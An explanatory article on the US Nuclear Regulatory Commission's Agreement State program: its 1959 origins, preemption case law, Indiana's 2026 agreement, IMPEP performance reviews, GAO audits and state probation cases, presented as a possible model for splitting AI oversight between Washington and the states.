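# The NRC Agreement State program as a model for dividing AI oversight between Washington and the states

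## Why Congress let states regulate some nuclear materials but not reactors

An Agreement State is a US state that has taken over the regulation of certain radioactive materials from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that has regulated civilian nuclear activity since 1975. The governor and the NRC's chairman sign an agreement, the NRC gives up its authority over those materials within the state, and a state agency issues the licenses, inspects the users and enforces the rules. Congress created the program in 1959 by adding Section 274 to the Atomic Energy Act. Indiana became the 41st Agreement State in September 2026. Some writers on AI policy now see the program as a possible model for AI oversight because it divides the oversight of one hazardous technology between Washington and the states.

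In an Agreement State, a hospital that treats cancer with radioisotopes (radioactive forms of chemical elements) gets its license from the state, and state inspectors check how the staff store and handle the material. But a company that runs a nuclear power plant needs an NRC license in every state. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Agreement States*, the agency keeps authority over all commercial power reactors, research reactors and fuel cycle facilities (the plants that make and process reactor fuel). It also regulates hospitals' radioactive materials in states without an agreement and in areas of exclusive federal jurisdiction, mostly Native American reservations and military bases.

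### The gap in the 1954 Act

Until 1954 the federal government held a monopoly on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies into the field under licenses from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, which both promoted and regulated nuclear technology. States kept their authority over the generation and sale of electricity but gained little else. The Supreme Court later concluded that Congress had contemplated no significant role for them, according to *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (Heflin 2023), a legal survey for the Congressional Research Service. But states were traditionally responsible for public health, and they had for years regulated X-ray machines and radium, neither of which the Act covered. A state could inspect a hospital's X-ray machine but had no clear authority over the radioactive cobalt in the same hospital.

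Congress had several proposals for closing this gap. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the House and Senate members who handled nuclear legislation, described the earlier attempts in its report on the 1959 bill, *Amendments to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1959). Senator Anderson proposed in 1956 that the AEC transfer whatever authority it found a state competent to assume. Representative Durham's bill of the same year would have left that judgment to the governors, giving the AEC six months to transfer authority after a governor certified that the state had a competent agency. In 1957 the AEC proposed that states enforce their own radiation standards alongside the federal ones, as long as the two did not conflict. In May 1959 Representative Fogarty introduced the *Radiation Hazards Act of 1959*, which would have given the Public Health Service primary responsibility for radiation protection.

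The version that became Public Law 86-373 on September 23, 1959 kept the AEC as the federal regulator and required both the governor and the AEC to sign each agreement. The governor certifies that the state's program is adequate to protect public health and safety. The federal agency must then agree and also find the program compatible with its own, which in practice means close enough to avoid conflicts, gaps and duplication.

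The committee distinguished radioisotopes from reactors mostly by the size of the possible harm. Radioisotopes were in wide use, but their hazard was "local and limited" and resembled hazards that states already handled. Reactors were more dangerous. In a letter to the committee, the AEC's general manager, A. R. Luedecke, gave two other reasons for keeping some areas under federal control. In some, interstate, national or international considerations might be paramount. In others, the technical safety questions were so complex that no state was likely to be ready for them in the foreseeable future.

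Some of those grounds are less permanent than others. States can hire engineers, and the committee accepted that they could become more capable. It called the bill "interim legislation" and thought Congress might need to revisit it in about five years. Section 274(a) also recognizes that further legislation may be desirable as states improve their capabilities. More than six decades later, reactor regulation is still federal, and Congress added to the list of federal activities when it amended that list in 1992.

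The committee also insisted that the same material be regulated by either the AEC or the state, "but not by both." Witnesses had warned that conflicting standards would hinder industry and endanger the public, so the committee struck the words "to the extent feasible" from the AEC's draft language on compatible standards. It expected states to take over gradually, one at a time, because only a few were nearly ready and others might need many years. It authorized federal training for state staff but did not intend to give states cash grants to run their programs.

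### What an agreement can transfer

Section 274 now stands in title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*. Under subsection (b), the NRC may discontinue its authority over any one or more of these materials:

- byproduct material, mainly radioisotopes, but also the waste from processing uranium and thorium ore;
- source material, meaning uranium and thorium;
- special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium) in quantities too small to form a critical mass, the amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

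Subsection (c) holds the federal list. Whatever else an agreement contains, the NRC keeps authority over:

- the construction and operation of reactors and other "production or utilization" facilities and, since 1992, of uranium enrichment plants;
- imports and exports of nuclear materials and reactors;
- the disposal of radioactive waste at sea;
- the disposal of any other material that the NRC considers too hazardous to leave to a state license.

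Even in an Agreement State, the NRC may also require the maker of a device containing nuclear material to get an NRC license before transferring it to anyone else. The AEC told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that manufacturers sold gauges, luminous markers and similar devices across the country and abroad, so the controls had to be uniform. It also expected proposals to put radioactive material in consumer goods, and thought only the federal government could decide how far to allow this. The rule covers only the transfer, not hazards in the factory or in the customer's hands. Separately, subsection (m) preserves the NRC's power to protect national security and restricted data and to prevent the theft or diversion of special nuclear material.

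Even without an agreement, states keep a role in nuclear regulation. Subsection (k) preserves the authority of state and local agencies to regulate nuclear activities "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards," so a state can apply its ordinary economic rules to a nuclear plant as it would to any other plant. When a company applies for a license that only the NRC can grant, subsection (l) requires the NRC to notify the state promptly and let its representatives offer evidence and question witnesses, without requiring them to take a side. The NRC still decides whether to grant the license.

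### Where the courts drew the line

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Heflin distinguishes three forms. In express preemption, Congress writes the displacement into the statute. Conflict preemption applies when nobody can obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so thorough that judges infer Congress left no room for state law, even if it is consistent with the federal rules. The Atomic Energy Act has no express preemption clause, so most of the nuclear cases have been about how far the federal field extends.

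Congress chose not to define exactly how far federal law preempted the states. At the 1959 hearings, the committee's counsel cited Minnesota, the first state that had tried to license reactors, and suggested stating explicitly that reactors were a federal matter. Robert Lowenstein, an AEC lawyer, answered that the agency would rather leave the precise extent of preemption to the courts. Representative Durham objected that the law should be clear enough to avoid litigation. The exchange appears in the dissent to *Northern States Power Company v. the State of Minnesota* (1971), in which the Eighth Circuit had to rule on the extent of preemption.

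That case concerned the Monticello plant on the Mississippi. In 1969 Minnesota's pollution agency gave the plant a waste permit with limits on radioactive releases that were much stricter than the AEC's. The two sets of limits did not directly conflict, since the company could have met both, but the court still struck down the state's. It reasoned that Congress had recognized state authority over materials only while an agreement was in effect, which would have been pointless if states already had that authority. Minnesota had no agreement, and no agreement could have covered a reactor's discharges. The majority also worried that states might be so overprotective that they stunted the industry, when Congress had left the balance between progress and safety to the AEC. Judge Van Oosterhout, dissenting, would have treated the federal limits as a minimum. He argued that Congress knew how to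 write a preemption clause and had chosen not to.

The Supreme Court affirmed the decision without a written opinion. Congress then gave some authority back to the states in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1977, which let them regulate radioactive air pollutants from nuclear plants and set stricter limits than the NRC's. Uniform emission limits for reactors were evidently less essential than the Eighth Circuit had supposed.

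A 1976 California law barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). It held that the federal government occupies the entire field of nuclear safety, except for powers Congress has expressly ceded, while states still decide questions of need, reliability, cost and land use. California said its reason was economic, since plants with nowhere to send their waste might become unpredictably expensive or have to shut down. The Court accepted that reason and refused to search for the legislature's true motive. It added that a state may not regulate how a plant is built or run for any reason.

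So a court could uphold or strike down the same moratorium depending on why a state passed it. Justice Blackmun, in a concurrence that Justice Stevens joined, called legislative motive an "elusive" test and would have let a state refuse new plants even out of fear of a meltdown. Later cases partly support his view. Heflin describes a 2013 decision in which the Second Circuit struck down two Vermont statutes on the continued operation of the Vermont Yankee plant. The judges reviewed the legislative record and found that lawmakers were worried about radiation and were looking for wording that would survive in court.

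The Supreme Court has also adjusted the boundary. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it upheld a state's power to award punitive damages after a radioactive leak, so state liability law still applied even though states could not regulate safety. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), it extended the test to effects, so that federal law also displaces any state law with a "direct and substantial" effect on safety in building or running a plant, whatever its motive.

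The most recent of these rulings, the Supreme Court's *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), concerned Virginia's ban on uranium mining. A company that wanted to mine a large deposit near Coles Hill argued that the ban was aimed at the radiation hazards of milling the ore and storing the waste, both of which federal law covers. Six justices rejected the argument because the NRC's authority begins only once uranium has left the ground, but they disagreed about whether courts should examine legislative motives. Justice Gorsuch and two colleagues wanted courts to stay out of them, while Justice Ginsburg and two others would not go that far. Chief Justice Roberts and two more justices dissented. Because there was no majority opinion, Heflin treats *Pacific Gas* as still controlling on motive, and SCOTUSblog's *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted* likewise calls the question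 open. Still, six justices agreed that Virginia could ban an activity that Congress had left unregulated, even if radiation was the reason.

### Why a state has to volunteer

States don't have to sign an agreement, and the NRC keeps regulating nuclear materials in the hospitals and factories of those that don't. A governor can apply to take over this responsibility, and the NRC "shall" sign once it has made the required findings, though it can later take the authority back. Lawyers use the term cooperative federalism for arrangements in which states run a program within federal standards.

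Congress could not have ordered the states to regulate nuclear materials, as the Supreme Court's ruling on a later nuclear waste law showed. By 1985 only three states had disposal sites for low-level radioactive waste, and 31 states faced a shortage, according to the Court. Congress adopted a plan developed by the National Governors' Association, under which every state would join a regional compact, build its own site or find some other way to dispose of its waste. A state that failed would have to "take title" to the waste within its borders, which meant owning it, taking possession of it and paying for any damage it caused. New York, which belonged to no compact, sued. In *New York v. United States* (1992), Justice O'Connor wrote for a 6–3 majority that the take-title provision violated the Tenth Amendment and exceeded Congress's power over commerce.

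Caminker, in an encyclopedia entry on *New York v. United States*, reads the decision together with *Printz v. United States* (1997). Congress may not commandeer state legislatures or officials to make or run a federal regulatory program, but it has ample room to encourage them. Its power to preempt state law lets it bar a state from setting radiation limits for a reactor, but not compel that state to license radioisotopes. A program like Section 274 therefore needs a federal regulator able to do the job in every state that declines, and some reason for the others to accept.

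The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still describes the appeal of these agreements as largely administrative, and money was not the reason for them in 1959. States already regulate X-ray machines and naturally occurring radioactive material, so they have staff who know the subject. An agreement also puts all the radiation sources in a hospital, factory or university under one regulator.

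## How a state takes over regulation and how the NRC checks its work

A state builds its regulatory program and then asks the NRC to approve it. The NRC expects the process to take about four years, including about a year for its own review of the final application. Indiana took more than five years. Its governor sent a letter of intent on June 11, 2021. Governor Mike Braun and the NRC's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, signed the agreement in Indianapolis on September 24, 2026, and it took effect six days later.

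Indiana spent most of that time drafting its application, from July 2021 to March 2025, according to the NRC's *Indiana Agreement Application Process*. In February 2024 the Indiana Department of Homeland Security (2024) told the NRC to expect a draft that April, and it sent a later version, with 25 documents, in March 2025. The steps after the formal request arrived in January 2026 took less than eight months.

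### Building the program

The application has seven parts: the state's legal authority, its rules, licensing, inspection, enforcement, staffing and training, and its response to incidents and allegations. Eleven NRC reviewers, four of them on the legal side, read Indiana's 2025 draft and returned three general, 94 specific and 20 editorial comments (NRC, *Comments on the Draft Indiana Application for an Agreement*, 2025).

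Some comments were trivial, such as a correction to a phone number, but others concerned powers that a regulator needs. The draft cited a law that let the department write licensing rules but did not specifically let it issue licenses, so the reviewers suggested another provision that might. They also asked Indiana to show that it could suspend a license in an emergency without first holding a hearing. One section of the state's law overrode other state agencies' regulations on nuclear materials, and the reviewers wanted to be sure that it would not affect the Health Department. Indiana agreed to amend the law, but the NRC later said it would accept a letter interpreting the law instead.

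The reviewers also checked Indiana's working procedures in detail. The state's licensing procedure told staff to delete the oldest application documents whenever new ones arrived. The NRC asked Indiana to keep the old documents until the state had released the site for unrestricted use, because whoever cleans up a site needs to know what its users did there.

Indiana put the new program in its Department of Homeland Security, although its Department of Health has regulated machines that produce radiation. An agreement makes a single regulator possible, but a hospital in Indiana may still deal with two agencies, both now in the state government.

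Indiana adopted 16 parts of the NRC's regulations by reference for its technical rules, so the state's rules point to the federal text instead of restating it. This is quick and leaves little room for accidental differences. NRC staff still found several sections that were not fully compatible with the federal requirements, according to *State of Indiana* (2026), the NRC notice summarizing their draft assessment. The state promised to correct those sections in its next round of rulemaking, and the staff recommended approval on that basis.

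Indiana's program has the equivalent of four full-time professional and technical staff for 213 licenses, or about 53 licenses each. All of them have a relevant bachelor's degree or an equivalent mix of education and experience, and each supervisor has worked in radiation protection for at least five years. To prepare, they joined NRC inspectors on visits to Indiana licensees and trained with license reviewers at the agency's regional office. In 2025 the NRC asked Indiana to recalculate its staffing needs against NRC data and noted that several employees still had courses to take. By 2026 the NRC considered the number of staff adequate.

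The state pays for its program, partly with license fees (Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing*, 2026). The NRC offers training but does not guarantee it. Under the NRC's policy statement on the Agreement State program (Federal Register, 2017), a state must train its own staff if the NRC can't.

### From certification to signature

The governor's formal request certifies that the state's program is adequate and includes the state's laws and regulations, a staffing plan, a description of its procedures and a proposed agreement. NRC staff then assess the program against 28 criteria, most of which date from 1981, and the agency must make two findings.

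The NRC presumes that its own program protects the public adequately, so to be adequate, a state program must protect people in the state at least as well. The policy statement lists five essential elements: legal authority, licensing, inspection and enforcement, qualified personnel, and the handling of incidents and allegations. Compatibility concerns a state program's effect on the rest of the country. A program that protects its own residents well still fails this test if it disrupts the national system.

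Both findings are partly predictions, because a state that applies has not yet run the program. NRC staff can check whether Indiana has an inspection procedure and people qualified to follow it, but not how well those people will inspect hospitals after the state takes over, which is one reason the NRC conducts later reviews.

On May 5, 2026, the NRC's commissioners approved publication of the proposed agreement with Indiana (Safford 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The Atomic Energy Act requires the agency to publish the terms once a week for four consecutive weeks before it signs. The first notice appeared on May 15, and the public had until June 15 to comment on the agreement, the NRC staff's draft assessment and whether Indiana had enough staff. The notice at first listed the full draft assessment as non-public, so the NRC issued a correction to make it available. After the comment period,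 the NRC staff write a final assessment and the commissioners vote again.

At the signing, Braun said the agreement meant "more power in the hands of Hoosiers, not Washington, D.C.," and linked it to "more reliable and affordable power," according to *Indiana Becomes 41st Agreement State, Takes Over Radioactive Materials Oversight* (2026). The first claim is fair, but the second is harder to follow because the agreement covers hospitals, universities and industrial users and leaves power plants with the NRC.

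Licensees didn't have to reapply, because each NRC license covered by the agreement became an Indiana license that stays valid until it expires or the state replaces it. The NRC (2026) expected to keep about 20 licenses in Indiana, along with its authority over federal agencies. The state and the NRC agreed to develop rules for recognizing each other's licenses and those of other Agreement States, so that companies can work across state lines.

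The transfer also changes which other laws apply. Federal agencies must consider environmental effects and historic sites before issuing a license. A state license is not a federal action, so the NRC says these reviews stop unless another federal agency is involved. Any replacement has to come from state law. For waste from processing uranium and thorium ore, Section 274 requires a state to provide a written environmental analysis, public comment and court review, but Indiana did not ask for authority over that waste.

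### Which rules a state must copy

The NRC sorts its regulations and other program requirements into categories by how closely a state must follow them. The policy statement that defines the categories is guidance and is not binding by itself. But the Act makes compatibility a condition of the agreement, and the NRC uses the categories to judge compatibility.

- Category A covers basic radiation protection standards, such as the dose limits in Part 20 of the NRC's regulations, and a few definitions, signs and labels that everyone needs to understand in the same way. The state's version must be essentially identical, so it can be neither looser nor stricter unless a federal statute allows the difference.
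- Category B covers matters that cross state lines, such as the transport of radioactive material and the certification of radiographers, who use radiation to look for flaws in welds and other metal parts. The state's rules must again be essentially identical, and the policy excludes economic factors from consideration.
- Category C covers other rules that the national system needs. A state must achieve the essential objective of each rule but may be stricter. It may not go so far as to prohibit a practice that the Act authorizes and that is in the national interest, unless it has an adequate health or environmental reason related to radiation. Inspection schedules work in a similar way: Indiana may visit a licensee more often than the NRC would, but not less often.
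- Category D covers rules that a state may leave out. Indiana adopted some of them anyway when it incorporated whole parts of the federal regulations.
- Category NRC covers matters that only the federal agency can regulate, such as imports and exports. A state may repeat these rules to inform its licensees but may not enforce them. Indiana's draft license application form offered "federal agency" as a type of applicant, and the reviewers asked the state to delete it.

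A separate label, H&S, marks rules with particular significance for health and safety. A state has to adopt the essential objectives of these rules to keep its program adequate, but it doesn't have to copy their wording. Indiana's draft confused this label with Category D in one place and promised "identical" rules in another, and the NRC corrected both.

The NRC can also keep control of a rule by choosing which legal authority to issue it under. If the NRC issues a security rule to protect public health and safety, Agreement States can adopt and enforce the rule. If it relies only on its power over the common defense and security, it enforces the rule itself, even at a state-licensed hospital. The agency explains this in a footnote to *Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program (IMPEP)* (2019), its directive on reviewing state programs.

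Whether a state can be stricter therefore depends on the category of each rule. It has room to be stricter under Category C, and it can add requirements on matters the NRC has not addressed, as long as they don't disrupt the national system. It has almost no room under Categories A and B, where the federal standard is both a minimum and a maximum.

The requirement that state programs stay compatible with the NRC's matters more than usual at the moment, because an executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. *Indiana will oversee some radioactive materials under new federal agreement* (Cassel, 2026) reported that Indiana was taking over while the agency rewrote its radiation safety rules. States normally have three years from the date a federal rule takes effect to put their own version into force, and six months for other program requirements, so different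 rules can apply in different states for a while. If the NRC relaxed a Category A dose limit, an Agreement State would have to relax its own limit too or risk a finding that its program was no longer compatible.

States have a say before that point. In its policy statement, the NRC promises them "early and substantive involvement" in writing the federal rules, and Indiana and the NRC agreed to tell each other about proposed changes. States can also work through the Organization of Agreement States, which represents their regulators in dealings with the NRC. But the NRC makes the final decision on federal rules.

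### How an IMPEP review works

Section 274 requires the NRC to periodically review the agreements and the states' work, which it does through the Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program (IMPEP). Each review team includes both NRC employees and staff from Agreement States, so a regulator from one state may examine another state's work. The NRC's own materials program goes through the same kind of review, and the agency scheduled one for June 2026.

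Before the main visit, the team leader sends the program a questionnaire, and team members join a sample of its inspections at different kinds of facilities. During the visit, the team reads a cross-section of licensing files, inspection reports and incident records from different employees. If it finds a weakness, it looks for the cause, such as poor training or frequent staff turnover. It then writes a draft report, and the program can correct factual errors.

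The 2019 directive set five indicators for every program:

- technical staffing and training;
- the status of the inspection program, including whether inspections happen on time;
- the technical quality of inspections;
- the technical quality of licensing actions;
- the technical quality of the response to incidents and allegations.

Four more indicators apply only where relevant: legislation and regulations, the evaluation of sealed sources and devices, low-level waste disposal, and uranium recovery. In February 2026 the NRC merged the two inspection indicators, as it told the states in *Implementation of Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program and Management Review Board Efficiencies*. That leaves four common indicators. Indiana did not take on waste disposal, uranium recovery, or the evaluation of sealed sources, so legislation and regulations should be the only additional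 indicator that applies to it.

The NRC uses the ratings on these indicators in making an overall finding. According to its summary of the process, *Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program (IMPEP)*, the NRC can find a state program adequate, adequate but in need of improvement, or inadequate. It separately finds the program compatible or not compatible.

The review team only recommends these findings. A Management Review Board of senior NRC officials considers the team's report, and the board's chair, a deputy executive director of the agency, makes the final decision. State regulators help gather and judge the evidence, but the Organization of Agreement States has only a nonvoting representative on the board.

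The NRC used to review programs every four years, or every five for those with a strong record. It has extended the standard interval to five years and the longer one to six. To qualify for six, a program already on a five-year cycle needs at least two consecutive reviews with every indicator satisfactory. A program on a four-year cycle can move to five if its latest review included no unsatisfactory rating, according to the NRC's *Performance-Based Extension to Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program Review Cycles*. New programs get their first review about 18 months after signing, which for Indiana would be around March 2028.

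At the same time, the NRC decided to examine some indicators remotely and to skip the board meeting when every indicator is satisfactory. It also closed the remaining board meetings to the public. The NRC says that states asked for closed meetings, that closing them will allow more candid discussion, and that the final reports will keep the process transparent. But outsiders learn less from a final report than from a meeting where they can hear a state dispute its rating.

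The NRC made the changes mainly to cut costs. It used to conduct about 10 to 12 reviews a year and now plans six to eight a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2030. Programs already under closer supervision keep their existing schedules, so known problems should get about as much attention as before. The greater risk is that a sound program loses experienced staff soon after a good review and nobody examines its files again for five or six years. A meeting halfway through each cycle might reveal the problem, but the NRC will now normally hold those meetings remotely too.

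### What the NRC can do about a weak program

The NRC usually begins with help. It can offer technical assistance, schedule the next review earlier, or send a team back to look only at the indicators that were weak. For more serious problems it has five responses, in rising order of severity:

1. Monitoring means that NRC staff stay in closer contact with the state's program than usual.
2. Heightened oversight is more formal, and the state has to prepare a plan for improvement.
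3. Probation puts the state on formal notice that it has to correct serious deficiencies if it wants to keep its agreement.
4. Suspension returns all or part of the state's authority to the NRC while the agreement remains in existence.
5. Termination ends all or part of the agreement, and the NRC takes back the licenses.

A state can appeal monitoring or heightened oversight to the NRC's executive director for operations. Before the NRC suspends or terminates an agreement, Section 274(j) requires it to give the state reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The NRC must also conclude either that the public would be at risk without the step or that the state has broken one of the section's requirements. If a governor asks to hand the program back, the policy statement does not require a hearing.

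Congress gave the NRC no financial penalty to use against a state. Many federal agencies can threaten to withhold a grant from a state that runs a program badly, but the NRC provides no grants for these programs. Its strongest sanction, taking back a state's authority, would also give it more work, because it would have to license and inspect the state's hospitals and factories again. By the NRC's count, Agreement States regulated about 16,000 licenses before Indiana joined, roughly 90 percent of the national total. The agency could probably take over a program like Indiana's, which has four staff, but taking over a large state's would be much harder.

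In 1980, Congress gave the NRC a separate emergency power to temporarily suspend all or part of an agreement without a hearing, after notifying the governor. The NRC can use this power only if a danger requires immediate action to protect people inside or outside the state and the state has failed to deal with the cause within a reasonable time. The U.S. Code allows the governor of "any State" to request an emergency suspension, which seems to let a governor ask for federal action against a danger from a neighboring state. The suspension lasts only as long as the emergency, and the NRC may do only what is necessary to contain or eliminate the danger.

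## How well the program has worked

Kentucky became the first Agreement State on March 26, 1962. The total reached 29 by 1993, 34 in 2007 and 37 in 2013. Indiana is the 41st, and West Virginia had told the NRC by March 2023 that it might apply. Agreement States' share of the country's radioactive materials licenses grew from about 65 percent in 1992 to about 90 percent just before Indiana joined. Indiana's 213 licenses bring it to roughly 91 percent. The NRC is now the main regulator of these materials in only nine states.

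Growth on this scale shows that governors like the arrangement, but it doesn't show that state inspectors do their job well. A state can want the license fees and a single regulator for all the radiation sources in its hospitals even if its inspectors are poor. For the program's first three decades, the NRC had no reliable way to assess their work.

### Comparing state and federal regulators

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, spent about a year on this problem. Its auditors visited four of the NRC's five regional offices and three Agreement States: Maryland, Tennessee and Texas. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1993), the NRC judged the states every two years on 29 indicators, using a questionnaire with more than 100 questions. It reviewed its own regional offices every year with 22 questions, none of which matched the states'.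 It asked states how many inspections were overdue, but asked its own offices only how many they had budgeted for and completed. It expected states to have 1 to 1.5 staff members for every 100 licenses and did not ask its own offices for the same ratio. (Indiana, with four staff for 213 licenses, has about 1.9.)

The NRC had no clear test for deciding when a state's program was failing. It had never declared a program inadequate or incompatible, even though several states did not meet its requirements. GAO recommended common indicators and specific criteria for suspending or revoking an agreement. GAO also said the NRC should not revoke any state's program until it could show that its own program was at least as effective.

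Accident figures could not settle how well the state programs worked. From 1986 through 1990, the NRC reported to Congress 91 "abnormal occurrences," meaning significant radiation incidents. Only 22 came from Agreement States. That is about 1.5 per 1,000 state licenses over the five years, against 8.6 per 1,000 NRC licenses, a rate almost six times as high. NRC officials did not believe the states were that much safer, because the two groups of licensees were similar. They presumed that some states were not reporting everything.

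GAO found several cases missing from the NRC's figures, including a 1988 leak in Georgia that cost the federal government at least $35 million, by a state official's estimate. The figures also omitted seven deaths at a Texas hospital in 1986 that radiation caused or contributed to. The states were not always to blame. Texas reported a 1987 case in which a radiography worker burned his hand, but the NRC office that handled the report never sent it to the staff who compiled the figures.

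Complete reporting would help, but serious accidents are too rare to be a good measure of a single state's program. At the rate reported in the late 1980s, a state with 213 licenses would have one abnormal occurrence about every six years. A weak program could easily go a decade without one, and bad luck could give a good program two in a year. The NRC also keeps a much broader database, with 4,512 events from 2011 through 2020, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022). These events include lost materials, leaks and overexposures. A regulator that looks harder will probably find more of them.

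Comparing Agreement States with the others is also flawed because states choose which group to be in. Those that apply presumably expect to manage the work, and a state that manages it badly can return it to the NRC. Only nine states now remain outside the program, so the comparison group is small. Nobody can tell from these figures whether people in Georgia or Texas would have been safer under the NRC.

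The NRC responded to the complaint about measurement by forming a task force on common measures, which GAO told Congress was in place by July 1993. The NRC's IMPEP reviews now apply common indicators to both state and federal programs.

### The undercover tests

GAO has also tested licensing by sending regulators applications from fictitious companies. *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney 2007) describes one application to the NRC and one to an Agreement State, which an NRC commissioner later identified as Maryland. The NRC issued a license in about four weeks. Maryland's examiner said she would visit the company first, and GAO withdrew the application.

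Maryland had long required visits to license applicants, while the NRC's guidance only suggested them. Its rule stopped an applicant that the NRC missed. After GAO reported its results, the NRC temporarily stopped issuing this type of license, and it later told its own offices and the states to visit every applicant they did not already know. This episode is the best evidence in the program's record for letting states be stricter.

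In the next test, by contrast, an Agreement State issued a license and an NRC regional office refused. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) covered three applications, two to Agreement States and one to the NRC office, and the second state also refused. White (2016), writing for the NRC, explained that the first state's staff had skipped some of the required checks. That state revoked the license once the NRC learned of the test.

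Over both tests, the NRC licensed one of two false applicants and the states licensed one of three. Five applications are far too few to rank the regulators, but the 2016 test shows that a good IMPEP rating did not guarantee that an official would look hard at a doubtful applicant. The state that issued the license in that test had satisfactory ratings on every indicator in its latest review. One of the regulators that refused had recently been under heightened oversight, partly because of problems with its licensing staff. Closer supervision may have made that regulator more careful, though one case can't show that.

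In 2022, GAO tested sellers instead of regulators. Its investigators bought radioactive material from two US vendors without a genuine license, in amounts that could cause permanent injury, and refused delivery. They traced the problem to the national system for checking licenses, so it did not depend on which regulator was in charge.

GAO made two recommendations and reported that both were still open in March 2026. The NRC had drafted a rule that would have addressed one of them, but in March 2024 its commissioners could not reach a decision on it. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) counted 18 recommendations to the NRC since 2012, 11 of which the agency had not carried out. When a federal agency is deadlocked, states that depend on it for common rules have to wait too.

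### Recent ratings

Most programs do well in their reviews. The counts below come from the NRC's *Annual Report on the National Materials Program Performance for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) and use each program's most recent rating. The adequacy figures include the NRC's own materials program, which counted as four programs until 2021 and as one since then. The compatibility figures cover the 39 states that had agreements at the time.

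| Rating | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 39 | 40 | 37 | 35 | 37 | 36 |
| Adequate but needs improvement | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Not adequate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compatible | 36 | 37 | 37 | 34 | 34 | 36 |
| Not compatible | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Four programs needed improvement in 2024: Arkansas, Mississippi, New York and Washington. Florida, New York and North Carolina were not compatible with the NRC's program, mainly because they were late in adopting NRC rules. Late adoption is a different kind of problem from poor inspections. Florida, for example, was rated satisfactory on all six of its other indicators, including the quality of its inspections and licensing.

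The row of zeros for inadequate programs is harder to interpret. In 2022 a review team found four of Mississippi's indicators unsatisfactory, including the quality of inspections and licensing, yet the NRC counted no inadequate programs that year. Either no program has been bad enough for the lowest rating, or the NRC avoids using it. The agency would have a reason to avoid it, since it might have to take over an inadequate program.

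The NRC has also changed how it reports on these programs to Congress. Its old target allowed no program to have more than one unsatisfactory indicator. Washington State's program had two in 2024, so the NRC missed the target. For 2025 the agency adopted a target that allows up to 20 percent of programs to be under extra supervision. It says the change had nothing to do with any particular state. With four of the 40 programs (10 percent) under heightened oversight, the NRC would have met the new target.

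### When a program gets into trouble

Georgia was the first state the NRC put on probation. It became an Agreement State in 1969 and has 400 to 500 licensees. Its ratings were all satisfactory in 2000, according to a timeline Georgia presented to the Organization of Agreement States. Five indicators needed improvement in 2004 and four in 2008. At the next review, in October 2012, two were unsatisfactory and three needed improvement.

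Staffing was a large part of Georgia's problem. GPB's *Feds Put Georgia Inspectors On Probation* reported that reviewers found too few staff in 2008 and, later, weaknesses in training and qualifications. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the state fired the program's manager shortly after the 2012 review. The NRC said there was no immediate threat to the public, but it told the governor that assurance of the program's ability to protect people "was degraded." The agency approved probation for the program in August 2013.

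Georgia had to write an improvement plan and go through another full review in early 2014. It also gave up evaluating the safety of sealed radioactive sources and the devices that contain them so that it could concentrate on the rest of its program. The NRC expected that taking on these evaluations would require up to half of one employee's time each year. It had not budgeted for this and planned to delay other work.

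The NRC ended Georgia's probation in August 2014, a year after it began, but kept the state under heightened oversight. Ten years later, Georgia's ratings were all satisfactory again. Probation seems to have worked, although the state also changed its management. But the NRC waited nine years after the first poor ratings to impose it.

Mississippi's program declined faster. The NRC found a significant drop in performance between its 2017 and 2022 reviews and put the state on probation in September 2022. At its next review, the NRC (2023) found that five indicators had improved, although staffing and training still needed work. It ended the probation that December. In a presentation to the Organization of Agreement States (2025), the state's regulators still listed funding and the loss of even one key employee among the risks to their recovery.

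Staffing was also a problem in two of the other programs that needed improvement in 2024. Arkansas was rated unsatisfactory on staffing and training. Washington State lost so many people in 2023 that it fell behind on inspections and licenses, and it hired contractors to help. The NRC's annual report lists turnover, retention and training as causes but doesn't mention salaries. These cases show how fragile a small program can be. If two of Indiana's four technical staff left, the remaining two would have about 107 licenses each.

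Idaho is the clearest case of a state giving up its program. According to GAO, Idaho ran the program so badly that the governor returned the authority to the NRC in 1991, although the NRC had not found the program inadequate. Idaho still had no agreement in March 2025. New York gave up only part of its authority. In 2023, Governor Kathy Hochul asked the NRC to take back the evaluation of sealed sources and devices, and the commissioners agreed within three months.

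These handovers were possible because the NRC still had its own licensing staff and rules. Whether it can keep enough of both depends partly on funding.

### Who pays

States pay for their own programs, and the NRC helps mostly in kind. It trains state inspectors and now also pays travel costs for some courses that states teach, Seeger and Flaherty reported in *NMP Year in Review*.

Tennessee's new rules for fusion machines show how a state can set its fees. K&L Gates' *Tennessee Establishes First-in-the-Nation State Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), an alert from a law firm, gives the figures. A company pays $50,000 to apply. It then pays an annual fee of $5,000 or the regulator's actual costs, whichever is greater. The least that a company could pay over five years is therefore:

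$50,000 + (5 × $5,000) = $75,000

If the regulator instead spent $40,000 a year on licensing and inspecting the company, the total would be:

$50,000 + (5 × $40,000) = $250,000

If a machine turns out to be expensive to regulate, the company pays the extra cost, so the state can afford to examine it closely. This design fails when the regulator has trouble hiring, because it can bill only for the staff it has.

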